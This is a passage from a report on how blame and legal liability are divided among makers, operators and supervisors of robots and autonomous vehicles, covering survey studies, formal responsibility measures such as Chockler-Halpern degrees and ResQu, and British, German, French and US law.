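People also still hold humans responsible for vehicles that need no driver. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine ambulances whose crews never needed to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash in ordinary driving, 21 named the crew as most responsible, eight named the driving system or its manufacturer, and five named the fire department. For a crash on an emergency run, 19 named the crew. Respondents trusted the ambulance less on emergency runs, but 30 of the 34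 named the same party in both situations. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85 per cent of the responsibility.

Many of these respondents might do the job they were judging, so outsiders' prejudice against operators can't explain their answers. They may have been thinking of professional duty or assumed that the crew could intervene. The survey didn't specify how the crash happened or whether anybody could have prevented it, and 34 people from one station cannot represent fire crews in general.

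### When the maker switches the robot off

Embodied Inc. sold Moxie, a small blue robot meant to teach children social skills by talking with them. When the company shut down and failed to keep the robots running, parents posted videos of their children sobbing. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults a four-minute selection of these videos and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering.

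Participants named the company most often, but some mentioned parents, developers, marketers and the government. Many objected that Moxie depended on the company's servers when its developers could have made some functions work offline. Democrats tended to emphasise the company's failures, while Republicans tended to focus on the parents who had let their children become so attached. Participants with children wrote about how to guide a child through the loss, while those without were more likely to criticise parents for buying the robot at all. Yang and colleagues sorted written answers into themes, so their results are better evidence of what people argued than of how far the groups differed. They did not survey families who had lost a Moxie.

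The parents supervised at home and could limit how much time a child spent with the robot, but they could not keep the servers running. Some participants blamed them, but the company remained the main target of blame. Perhaps this is because no parent did anything at the moment of the shutdown that could be mistaken for its cause, whereas a driver is at the wheel when the car crashes.

### Blame, cause and compensation

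These studies measured different things under similar names. Awad and Levine combined blame with causation. Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked about "operational responsibility" without defining it further. None of these three studies of crashes asked who should compensate the victim. Someone could consistently think that the floor manager deserves the most blame for the collision in the waiting room, the robot's speed was the main cause, and the hospital should pay, but a single rating of responsibility would hide the differences between these judgments.

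The crash stories were also short and invented. Awad and Levine acknowledge that people who hear about a real crash will encounter upsetting details, opinion pieces and the views of community leaders. None of the experiments with crashes or hospital software compared people whose preferences the system followed, so they are little help in predicting how the public would judge a principal such as Viktor, who chose an aggressive driving style.

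### Should responsibility follow ordinary judgement?

*In the loop, out of sync* argues that rules for overseeing AI must fit ordinary intuitions about responsibility as well as being justified. If rules assign responsibility in ways that seem arbitrary or unfair, people may stop respecting them. If the hospital announced that its floor manager bore no responsibility because the design was at fault, visitors who had seen her holding the stop button might conclude that the hospital was protecting its staff. Philosophers such as Tigard and Coeckelbergh could give ordinary judgement still more weight, because they think human practices help to determine what responsibility is.

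Others treat the same findings as evidence of a bias to correct. Beckers and colleagues want the public to learn how badly people supervise automation. Awad and Levine worry that if the public excuses the machine, makers will feel too little pressure to improve it. They suggest federal safety standards as an alternative to relying on juries. They point out that before the 1960s American car makers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed crashes on drivers. The makers improved their designs only after the law required cars to protect people in a crash.

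Stedtler and Leventi criticize ordinary blame more generally. They think it often enforces social expectations and power when it appears to enforce morality. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who feels that he is doing wrong when he refuses to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave. They fear that robots with feminine voices and servile jobs will strengthen expectations about how women should behave and who should put things right after a mistake. Their evidence about robots is indirect. For example, they cite a finding that men liked male robots, but not female ones, for refusing morally questionable commands, which concerns liking more than blame. But Huck's case still shows that a widely shared feeling of guilt or blame can be mistaken.

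The argument about public acceptance gives officials a good reason to explain an unpopular verdict, but it doesn't require them to adopt a popular one. Basing responsibility on human practices doesn't require that either, because people commonly accept "I couldn't have stopped it" as a reason to blame someone less. Stedtler and Leventi also cite research by Monroe and Malle in which participants revised their blame when they received new evidence. An inquiry that shows the public how little a supervisor could do therefore applies a standard that people already accept.

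Anyone who wants to correct a bias in how people divide blame must first show that the bias exists. The 2.6-point gap in the representative American sample leaves little to correct, and a driver who reads the news when he should be supervising may deserve the blame he gets. The case for a bias is much stronger with the daydreaming driver, and with the nurse whose rating stayed the same however badly others had designed the system.

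The way people assign blame can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Awad and Levine warn that drivers may learn not to correct a car that wrongly overrides them, because people will blame the car if they leave the error alone. Their first study suggests a similar problem for human supervisors. Participants gave a standby human 87 points of blame for a mistaken intervention that killed someone, and 73 for failing to intervene when the machine was also at fault. If people judged the floor manager in the same way, she would have reason to hesitate before pressing the stop button.

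## Methods for mapping and measuring each party's responsibility

The participants in these experiments judged blame by intuition. Engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have devised explicit methods for assigning responsibility, which at least let two investigators see where they disagree. Some methods map who was responsible for what, and others express each party's responsibility as a number.

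### Actor A is responsible for occurrence O

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, describe a way to draw such a map. Porter, who had earlier traced responsibility to the people who delegate tasks to robots, developed it with engineers, lawyers and a philosopher at the University of York, and they have since revised it. They rewrite every claim about responsibility in the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", which leaves an investigator three things to specify:

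- **The actor.** This is a person, an institution or a machine.
- **The sense of "responsible".** Responsibility can be causal, legal or moral, or it can belong to a role. Moral responsibility has two levels. If an occurrence is attributable to someone, it is reasonable to ask for their reasons. If they are also accountable for it, they deserve blame or a demand for an apology.
- **The occurrence.** This is a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as a death. An asterisk marks a machine's decisions, actions and omissions, so that nobody confuses them with a person's.

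The method rules out some combinations. A machine can cause an accident and have tasks, but it cannot have duties or be morally or legally responsible. It has no legal duties or liability because no legal system treats it as a legal person, and it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. A company therefore cannot transfer responsibility to its robot.

Each sense of responsibility has its own test. An event counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The result is attributable to a person who helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. To be accountable, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or of an ordinary standard of care. To assess role responsibility, the investigator checks whether the person's job was clear, suited to the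 context, achievable and free of conflict with their other duties. A job that requires someone to take instant control of a self-driving car fails this check.

Porter and colleagues try the method on an invented collision at sea. An operator on shore is remotely steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that the ship will hit a crewed vessel unless it changes course. Before he can act, the connection fails and the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining hard, and salt covers the cameras, which nobody has maintained properly. The software cannot classify the other vessel in time, and the collision kills several of its crew.

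The investigator starts with the deaths, works back through their causes, and then adds roles, legal liability and moral responsibility. The operator sent no signal, but he couldn't have sent one, so this omission is not attributable to him. If he could have raised an alarm with the other crew and didn't, the investigator adds that omission to the map and tests it separately. The ship's owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could probably have foreseen the danger of leaving them dirty. The manufacturer decided that the collision-avoidance software was safe to install. It is less clear whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that the software's inability to recognise every obstacle might kill someone.

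The most useful part of the method is its requirement that the investigator name the occurrence each party is responsible for. At Tempe, for example, Vasquez was responsible for not watching the road, while Uber was responsible for cutting the crew to one person. Porter and colleagues agree that she was negligent, but they object that she alone bore criminal liability although the engineering failures were well documented. They call a person in this position a "liability sink".

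The result still depends on who draws the map. Porter and colleagues leave regulators and certification bodies out of their example to keep the diagrams readable, and an investigator working for a manufacturer might be tempted to leave out more parties. The arrows on the map also have no weights, so an investigator who finds that six parties contributed to the deaths has no rule for comparing their responsibility.

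### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a rule for scoring each party's causal contribution to an outcome. A party whose act was not a cause of the outcome scores 0. Otherwise the score is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes to the facts that would make the outcome depend on that party's act. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each voter scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner scores 1.

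Suppose a robot forklift starts moving when either of two dispatchers sends a "go" command. Both send it at the same moment, and the forklift runs over a cleaner's foot. If one dispatcher had not sent her command, the accident would still have happened. Her command makes a difference only if the other dispatcher's command is removed, so *k* is 1 and each command scores 1/2.

Two supervisors were watching the forklift, each with a working stop button, and neither pressed it. Either supervisor alone could have prevented the accident, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. Their scores can add up to 2 because they are not shares of a fixed amount. This fits the earlier judgement that adding a second person with a stop button does not halve the first person's blame.

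| What happened | *k* | Each party's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two commands was enough, and both dispatchers sent one | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either of two supervisors could have stopped the forklift, and neither did | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stopping it required both buttons, and neither supervisor pressed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any of ten commands was enough, and all ten dispatchers sent one | 9 | 1/10 | 1 |

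*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives an example with the same structure. Lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match. If either is enough to start the fire, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and if the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each has a degree of 1.

The case of the ten dispatchers shows why the score is a poor measure of guilt. Someone who joins nine others in giving a fatal order scores only 1/10, although she may have wanted the death as much as if she had given the order alone. Kiener and Zimmerman deny that responsibility shrinks as more people share it, so they would reject the conclusion that she is only a tenth as guilty. The opposite problem arises when every contribution was necessary. In the waiting-room collision, the firm's speed setting, the remote worker's detour and the nurse's order all score 1, because the robot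 would have missed the visitor if any one of them had been absent. The score therefore cannot distinguish the nurse's responsibility from the firm's.

The score also depends on how the investigator models the events. Suppose the forklift obeys whichever command arrives first and ignores the other. The dispatcher whose command arrived second scores 0, though she did the same thing as her colleague. Her colleague scores 1 if the investigator allows an imaginary case in which only the second command is sent but it still has no effect, and 1/2 if the investigator rules out that case as unrealistic.

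Halpern himself calls the definition naive. He considers halving the score with each further change, so that three changes would give 1/8 instead of 1/4, and giving some parties more weight than others. He reports some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, although they may also consider how many ways a person's act could have been decisive. The facts of an accident do not determine which formula to use.

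### Blame and what the person believed

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame that does. To calculate it, the investigator lists the situations the person considered possible before acting, multiplies the person's degree of responsibility in each situation by the probability the person gave to that situation, and adds up the results.

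The table applies this to one of the dispatchers, using invented probabilities. It shows what she believed and what she would have believed if she had read the cleaning rota on the wall.

| Situation | Her degree of responsibility for an injury | Probability she gave it | Probability if she had read the rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aisle is empty | 0 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| A cleaner is there, and hers is the only command | 1 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
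| A cleaner is there, and the other dispatcher also sends a command | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| **Degree of blame** | | **0.015** | **0.80** |

Given her actual beliefs, her degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.015. If reading the rota was part of her job, the figure of 0.80 seems more appropriate. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but high given what he should have known. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to decide separately which to use.

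A person can have some blame without any causal responsibility. In another of their examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, though they acknowledge that moral judgement seems to need both. A dispatcher who hoped to hit the cleaner would therefore get the same degree of blame, 0.015, as one who hoped the aisle was empty. The degree of blame is best understood as the risk of causing harm that a person took, or should have known she was taking. It does not account for whether she had a good reason to take that risk.

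### A measure for people who work with machines

Designers want to know before an accident how much a supervisor will contribute. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that a score of the form 1/(1 + *k*) is unsuitable for this because it applies to known actions that led to a known outcome. They instead estimate a person's average contribution over many future events.

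Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of one bit, and a choice that is certain has none. In a simple case where a machine gives one of two signals and a person then chooses one of two actions, the formula is:

responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the machine's signal. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the choice, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known.

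Suppose a machine recommends stopping a robot in half of all cases. A supervisor who always follows the recommendation scores 0, since anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her choice. If her choices are unrelated to the recommendation, she scores 1. If she departs from it one time in ten, whether or not it says to stop, the remaining uncertainty about her choice is about 0.47 bits out of 1, so she scores about 0.47.

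The model's inputs are the accuracy of the person and the machine, the division of tasks between them, the probability of each situation, and the severity of each kind of mistake. The model uses these to calculate what a rational person would do. It assumes that the inputs are fully known and do not change, and it does not account for timing.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors in 30 milk containers send an alert when a container is empty, and the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. He can climb up and look inside first, but if the container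 is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

The alerts are correct 99.975 per cent of the time, while the operators estimated that they could judge a container's state correctly 90 per cent of the time. When an operator suspects a false alert, the container still has a 99.8 per cent chance of being empty. The expected cost is then about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for pressing the button. A rational operator therefore always presses the button, and his responsibility score is 0.

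The other measures give different results for an operator who obeys a false alert and ruins the milk:

| Measure | Operator's score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | The milk would have survived if he had not pressed the button |
| Degree of blame | About 0.00003, or 0.002 if he suspected a false alert | The risk of ruining the milk, as he saw it |
| ResQu | 0 | What his choices add to the alerts over the long run |

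These scores are consistent with one another because they measure different things. But a company could choose whichever score suited it, so a report that an operator was "zero per cent responsible" means little unless it names the measure.

Douer and colleagues then described such a loss to five members of staff. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was out of the room when the alert came. The control-room operator thought a colleague who obeyed the alert had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor held that colleague fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. Five people in one factory are weak evidence about people in general, but Douer and colleagues report a similar pattern in an earlier laboratory experiment with an automated decision aid, in which participants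 considered another person more responsible than themselves in the same situation. The model also predicted how people in that experiment behaved and how responsible they felt.

Douer et al. treat the judgement of the operator's colleagues as a bias, but the shift supervisor gave a reason for his, which was that the operator could have called him back. The model allowed the operator only to press the button or climb the container. If the operator suspected a false alert, a call would have been worthwhile as long as it cost less than about 11 shekels of working time and the supervisor remembered filling the container. With that option included, the rational operator would not always press the button at once, and the operator's score might rise above 0. The result therefore depends on which actions the model includes.

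A high score can also be misleading. A supervisor who decided by tossing a coin would score 1, because her choices would be independent of the machine. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the supervisor is rational, but an investigator who applied the formula to a real supervisor's record could mistake erratic decisions for meaningful control.

The measure is more useful as a warning to designers. Douer and Meyer applied it to autonomous weapons and found that people often contribute little even when they perform major functions. Requiring a human to approve each attack may therefore add very little if that person has no independent information.

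### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that for some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility among individuals:

- **Attributability.** A party gets a share only if its action affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability.** A party's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could have predicted that type of outcome when it acted.
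- **Non-vacuity.** At least one party has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups in which at least one person and one machine influence each other in a loop. Each machine gets an autonomy score, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If *a* is the lowest such score in the loop and *n* is the number of parties in the smallest loop, the proof runs as follows:

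1. To predict the result, each party must predict what the others will do, including the autonomous machines. Nobody's foresight can therefore exceed 1 − *a*.
2. By the foreseeability requirement, nobody's share can exceed 1 − *a* either.
3. Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, so the shares for those outcomes add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

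This threshold, the "accountability horizon", is about 0.67 for a loop of three. If *a* is 0.7, nobody can have a share above 0.3, so the three shares total at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that no audit or oversight board can solve the problem while the machines remain as autonomous as before.

A robot and its supervisor form a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5. If the robot acts outside what the supervisor would approve one time in twenty, its autonomy score cannot exceed 0.05, however independent its beliefs are. Most supervised robots are therefore probably far below the threshold. The paper's worked examples also fall below their threshold of about 0.67, with a set of clinical decision systems scoring 0.175 and a group of trading programs scoring 0.621. The trading programs cross the threshold only when their autonomy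 is increased. The theorem held in all 3,000 simulated groups, but Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that this tests whether the mathematics is consistent, not whether the model fits real systems.

The assumptions are more doubtful than the arithmetic. The completeness assumption treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. But if two supervisors are each fully responsible for not stopping a forklift, there is no fixed amount to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite a legal doctrine under which each of several defendants may be liable for the whole harm.

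The foreseeability requirement can leave responsibility unassigned even without AI. Suppose a driver in an ordinary car runs a red light, knowing that there is a one per cent chance of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian. Her share cannot exceed 0.01, which leaves 99 per cent of the responsibility unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but their argument assumes that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1. The driver's case is a counterexample. Her blame depends on whether she should have taken the risk, and even a small risk can be inexcusable.

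The model also gives shares of responsibility to machines. Porter and colleagues, like most others in this debate, hold that only people can be responsible. If they are right, only the supervisor can hold a share in a loop of two, and her share cannot exceed 1 − *a*. Some responsibility would then go unassigned whenever the robot's autonomy is above zero, which is hard to believe if the robot almost always does what its supervisor wants.

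Finally, the proof requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. Such an outcome is hard to find for a robot, since its maker can change how it responds to the supervisor and its owner can limit its speed. The maker and owner often have the most control, but the proof gives them no share. The proof also assumes that people and machines settle into a stable pattern of responses, which is more plausible for trading programs than for a robot that hits someone within two seconds.

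The theorem also has an odd consequence for supervision. However autonomous the machines are, it applies only to groups with feedback loops. It might not cover a robot that nobody watched or corrected, while a supervisor who responded to the robot would create the required loop. Nyholm, by contrast, treats supervision as a reason to think that someone is responsible. The theorem is best read as a conditional version of Matthias's argument that holds only if responsibility is a fixed amount and foresight limits each person's share of it.

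### The records these methods need

Applying any of these methods to a real accident requires evidence of what happened. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could work out why the robot acted as it did.

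IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE completed in 2021, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test. It sets levels from 0 upwards for several groups that need different information, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For example, a bystander may only need to know that a robot is recording her, while an investigator needs the recording.

An investigator also needs to know whom to ask. In 2010 a group of experts convened by two British research councils drew up five principles of robotics, the last of which is that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. They suggested this might work like car registration. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could then look up a name even if the robot had driven away. A register would give the pedestrian a person or company to contact, but that party may have done nothing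 wrong.

Each method needs different records, and information that no recorder in the robot can supply:

| Method | Useful records | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Map of actors and occurrences | Who did what, and when | Each person's duties, and whether they were achievable |
| Degree of responsibility | The order of commands, and which took effect | What would have happened if someone had acted differently |
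| Degree of blame | What each person's screen showed | What the person believed, and what they should have checked |
| ResQu | Months of signals and responses | The costs of mistakes, and which actions were open to the person |

Better records can change a party's degree of responsibility. In the warehouse, accurate timestamps could show that one dispatcher's command arrived second and had no effect, which would lower her degree from 1/2 to 0. The timestamps would not show whether she was less careless than her colleague.

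A log also records only what happened, so finding out whether a supervisor could have prevented a collision requires a model of the robot's brakes, the connection and a person's reaction time. Volvo did this kind of modelling when it simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Such a model rests on assumptions, and the party that builds it may have a stake in the result.

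People make many important decisions far from the robot. The recordings from the car at Tempe showed where Vasquez was looking, but investigators had to examine the company to learn why she was alone in the car and how seldom managers watched the recordings. Investigators who rely only on the robot's log will learn most about the people nearest to the robot and may blame them for that reason. An ethical black box could therefore help create a moral crumple zone, unless investigators can also see the maker's test results, the owner's near-miss reports and the messages in which managers set their targets.

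Even complete records would not settle the moral judgement. Suppose we know from a log that a supervisor saw a warning four seconds before a collision, hesitated for three seconds and pressed the button too late. Whether she should have been faster depends on what we can fairly expect of someone in her position, and on how many false warnings she had already had that morning.

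## Who answers for a robot in law

A court must decide who pays for an injury, and sometimes whom to punish, even when the robot's log is ambiguous. Long before robots existed, judges divided responsibility among owners, bosses and operators in disputes about cranes, stolen cars and hired workers. Some of their answers also suit robots well.

### Older rules for divided control

Under the English rule of vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people whom an employee negligently injures in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule places liability on the organisation whose business the employee was carrying on, which is usually a principal and often a supervisor too. German law puts more weight on supervision, because section 831 of the Civil Code lets an employer escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care.

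Vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer. If the floor manager carelessly ignores her handset, the hospital pays for her mistake. But the hospital is not vicariously liable if the robot hits a visitor even though every employee took care, because a robot is not an employee and cannot be negligent.

Liability is harder to assign when one firm lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver negligently injured a man. The stevedores told the driver what to lift and where to put it, but only the harbour authority could tell him how to work the controls. The House of Lords therefore held the authority liable, even though the hire contract described the driver as the stevedores' servant. Under this borrowed-servant doctrine, liability depends more on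 who controls how the work is done than on who decides what the work should achieve.

The remote worker who approved the detour through the waiting room was in a similar position. The hospital decided what the robot should fetch, but the robot's maker trained the worker and told him how to answer requests, so the maker would probably pay for his mistakes. An English court can also hold two employers liable for one worker. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting, broke a sprinkler pipe and flooded a factory. Men from two firms had been supervising him, and the Court of Appeal made each firm pay half the damages.

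Under what is now article 1242 of the French Civil Code, people are liable for damage done by things in their custody, and since 1930 the victim has not had to prove fault. In the leading case on custody, a thief took a Dr Franck's car and hit and killed a postman. In 1941 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that Franck was no longer the car's custodian because he had lost the use, direction and control of it. These three powers roughly correspond to the roles of principal, operator and supervisor, and the doctrine is easiest to apply when one person holds all three. An employee who handles a thing for an employer does not become its custodian.

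After oxygen cylinders exploded while a carrier was delivering them, French judges began to separate custody of a thing's structure, which may stay with the maker, from custody of its behaviour, which passes to the user. The distinction works for a gas cylinder but is harder to apply to a robot whose maker can change its behaviour with an update.

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle pay for injuries caused by its operation, whoever was at fault, unless the cause was force majeure. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and can decide how it is used. The rule thus places liability on the principal, and lawmakers justify it by the danger that vehicles bring onto the road. The driver is also liable, but can avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault.

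If nobody was careless, the choice between these doctrines could decide whether the visitor with the broken ankle receives anything. In England she would probably have to prove that the robot was defective. In France a private hospital would normally have to pay as the robot's custodian. The German keeper's rule would probably not help her, because it exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h. It makes an exception for autonomous vehicles, but that exception is meant for those approved for public roads.

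### Britain's three roles

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government may authorise a vehicle that can do this safely and legally, in at least some places and conditions. Duties that used to belong to the driver then fall to other parties:

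| Role in the Act | Who this is | Main duty | Closest role in this report's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Typically the company behind the driving system | Keep the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally | Maker |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it | Take over when the vehicle demands it in good time | Operator in reserve |
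| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A company that runs journeys on which nobody on board need be ready to drive | Detect problems during the journey and respond to them | Supervisor |

A user-in-charge gets most of her legal protection from not being a supervisor. If Priya is reading a novel in an authorised car with its self-driving feature switched on and the car runs a red light, she has committed no offence, because a user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives.

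Her position changes if the car needs her to drive:

1. The car issues a "transition demand", which she must be able to perceive, whatever disabilities she has.
2. It keeps driving safely and legally for a set period, which must be long enough for her to prepare and take control.
3. If she takes over in time, but the car has left her in a situation where an offence is unavoidable, she stays immune as long as she drives as a careful and competent driver would.
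4. If she ignores the demand, she loses her immunity when the period ends.
5. The car must still deal safely with her failure to respond. If it doesn't, and an offence results from this, she is immune after all.

These rules avoid the sort of job that Porter and colleagues reject, in which a person must take control instantly. Priya still has other duties as a driver. Her immunity under the Act's criminal liability provisions does not cover her condition or qualifications, so she commits an offence if she is drunk. It also excludes some parking offences and unpaid tolls, and she loses it if she has deliberately tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. In court she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge.

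If a car commits a traffic offence, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. A public register will record the self-driving entity for every authorised vehicle, much as the British research councils' experts wanted for robots.

Most of this scheme is not yet in force. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government cannot authorise any vehicle until it issues a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft statement ran until 9 September 2026. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, and from 7 January 2027 companies may not use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market vehicles that the government has not approved as self-driving. The full set of regulations is planned for late 2027, according to *Who Is Liable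 When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London solicitors Anthony Gold. Priya will not have immunity until the relevant sections come into force.

A smaller change is already fully in force, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. Existing law makes it an offence to fit a part that would make a vehicle dangerous to use on the road. A newer section extends that law to software, so that "fitting" a part now includes installing a program.

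### London's safety drivers

On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve, a British company that makes driving software, began carrying passengers in London in self-driving electric Fords. The city's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for one year, each with a licensed driver behind the wheel (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). During a demonstration two days before the launch, a driver briefly had to take back control at a junction near Big Ben (The Straits Times, *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*).

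Under an earlier statute, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident in a public place while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured victim, who does not have to prove fault. The law firm DWF notes that the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, for example by bringing a product liability claim against the manufacturer. A victim who was partly at fault may receive less.

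This is hard to apply to the London cars because a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. According to Anthony Gold's article, a safety driver would appear to rule out the insurer's special duty, though this depends on the driver's responsibilities and not just their presence. The companies still need approval to run without a safety driver, according to Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver*, so it would be hard for Wayve to maintain that its cars don't need a monitor and carry one only as a precaution.

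The other, more basic obstacle is that the London Fords may not count as "automated vehicles" under the 2018 Act. The Act requires the government to keep a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and in the text reproduced by the legal database vLex, an "automated vehicle" means a vehicle on that list. If the Fords are not on it, the special duty does not apply, whatever their drivers do. Antena 3's *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra*, citing the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, reports that the city licensed them as ordinary private-hire cars and not as automated vehicles. A taxi licence is separate from a place on the national list, so this is only weak evidence that the Fords are not listed.

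Someone hurt by one of these cars will therefore probably have to rely on ordinary law. Two invented collisions show what that means:

- The car drifts towards a cyclist for four seconds while the safety driver looks at a shop window. He has been negligent, and the cyclist can claim against him and his employer. Ordinary compulsory motor insurance should cover the claim.
- The car swerves without warning and hits the cyclist 0.3 seconds later. No driver could have reacted in time, so the safety driver has not been negligent. The cyclist has to show that the car or its software was defective, which may require logs, experts and years of litigation.

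If the same swerve happened in a listed car that needed no monitoring, the insurer would have to pay. Adding a supervisor may make the street safer but can leave victims of the remaining accidents worse off. Parliament could correct this by requiring insurers to pay in supervised trials too.

The safety driver is more exposed to prosecution than Priya, who may read her novel. He would not become a user-in-charge even if the 2024 Act were fully in force, because he is monitoring the car so that he can intervene. In British trials he has the same responsibility for the vehicle as any other driver, and he could be prosecuted for looking at the shop window.

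### A named supervisor, a permit holder or the software itself

Germany has allowed cars without drivers in approved areas since July 2021, if each has a "technical supervisor". The Road Traffic Act defines this as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly. When the car signals that it cannot continue, they must assess the manoeuvre it suggests and decide whether to approve it. They must also deactivate the car if it signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if it has stopped itself for safety.

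A remote worker at Waymo does a similar job when a car sends a request for advice, but German law names the role, lists its duties and requires that the supervisor be able to stop the car. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor proposes and not carry it out if it would endanger people. This rule is meant to catch wrong answers like the one in Austin, though it would have helped there only if the car had been able to detect that passing the school bus was dangerous.

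In Germany, a car's keeper has to pay for injuries even if the keeper was not at fault. The limit is €10 million per accident if the car was driving autonomously, twice the usual amount. The keeper must also insure the technical supervisor against liability. A victim who sues the supervisor personally has to prove fault, whereas the driver of an ordinary car has to disprove it. German law separates the person who makes the urgent decision from the party that pays, and a supervisor probably needs this protection when several cars need help at once.

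American states have concentrated on the narrower question of who gets the traffic ticket. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because, they wrote on Facebook, "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Popular Science contrasts this with parking fines, which go to a car's registered owner regardless of who parked it. Waymo received 589 parking fines in San Francisco in 2024, totaling $65,065.

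In Texas, a vehicle's owner or the holder of the authorisation to run it is responsible for any traffic offence committed while the automated driving system is engaged, according to the Czech news site Volný. The state's motor vehicle department can restrict, suspend or cancel the authorisation. Under this rule, the police can pursue the owner or authorisation holder without finding out which engineer or remote worker made the mistake, though the party they pursue may not be the one most to blame.

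Florida's law treats the driving system itself as the vehicle's operator once someone engages it. According to Legal Reader, a fully autonomous vehicle must also carry insurance, including $1 million of liability cover, but the statute does not establish who is accountable after a collision. Calling the system the operator makes sense as a way to allow cars without licensed drivers, but it is an odd account of responsibility, and the law still has to find a person or company to answer for the software.

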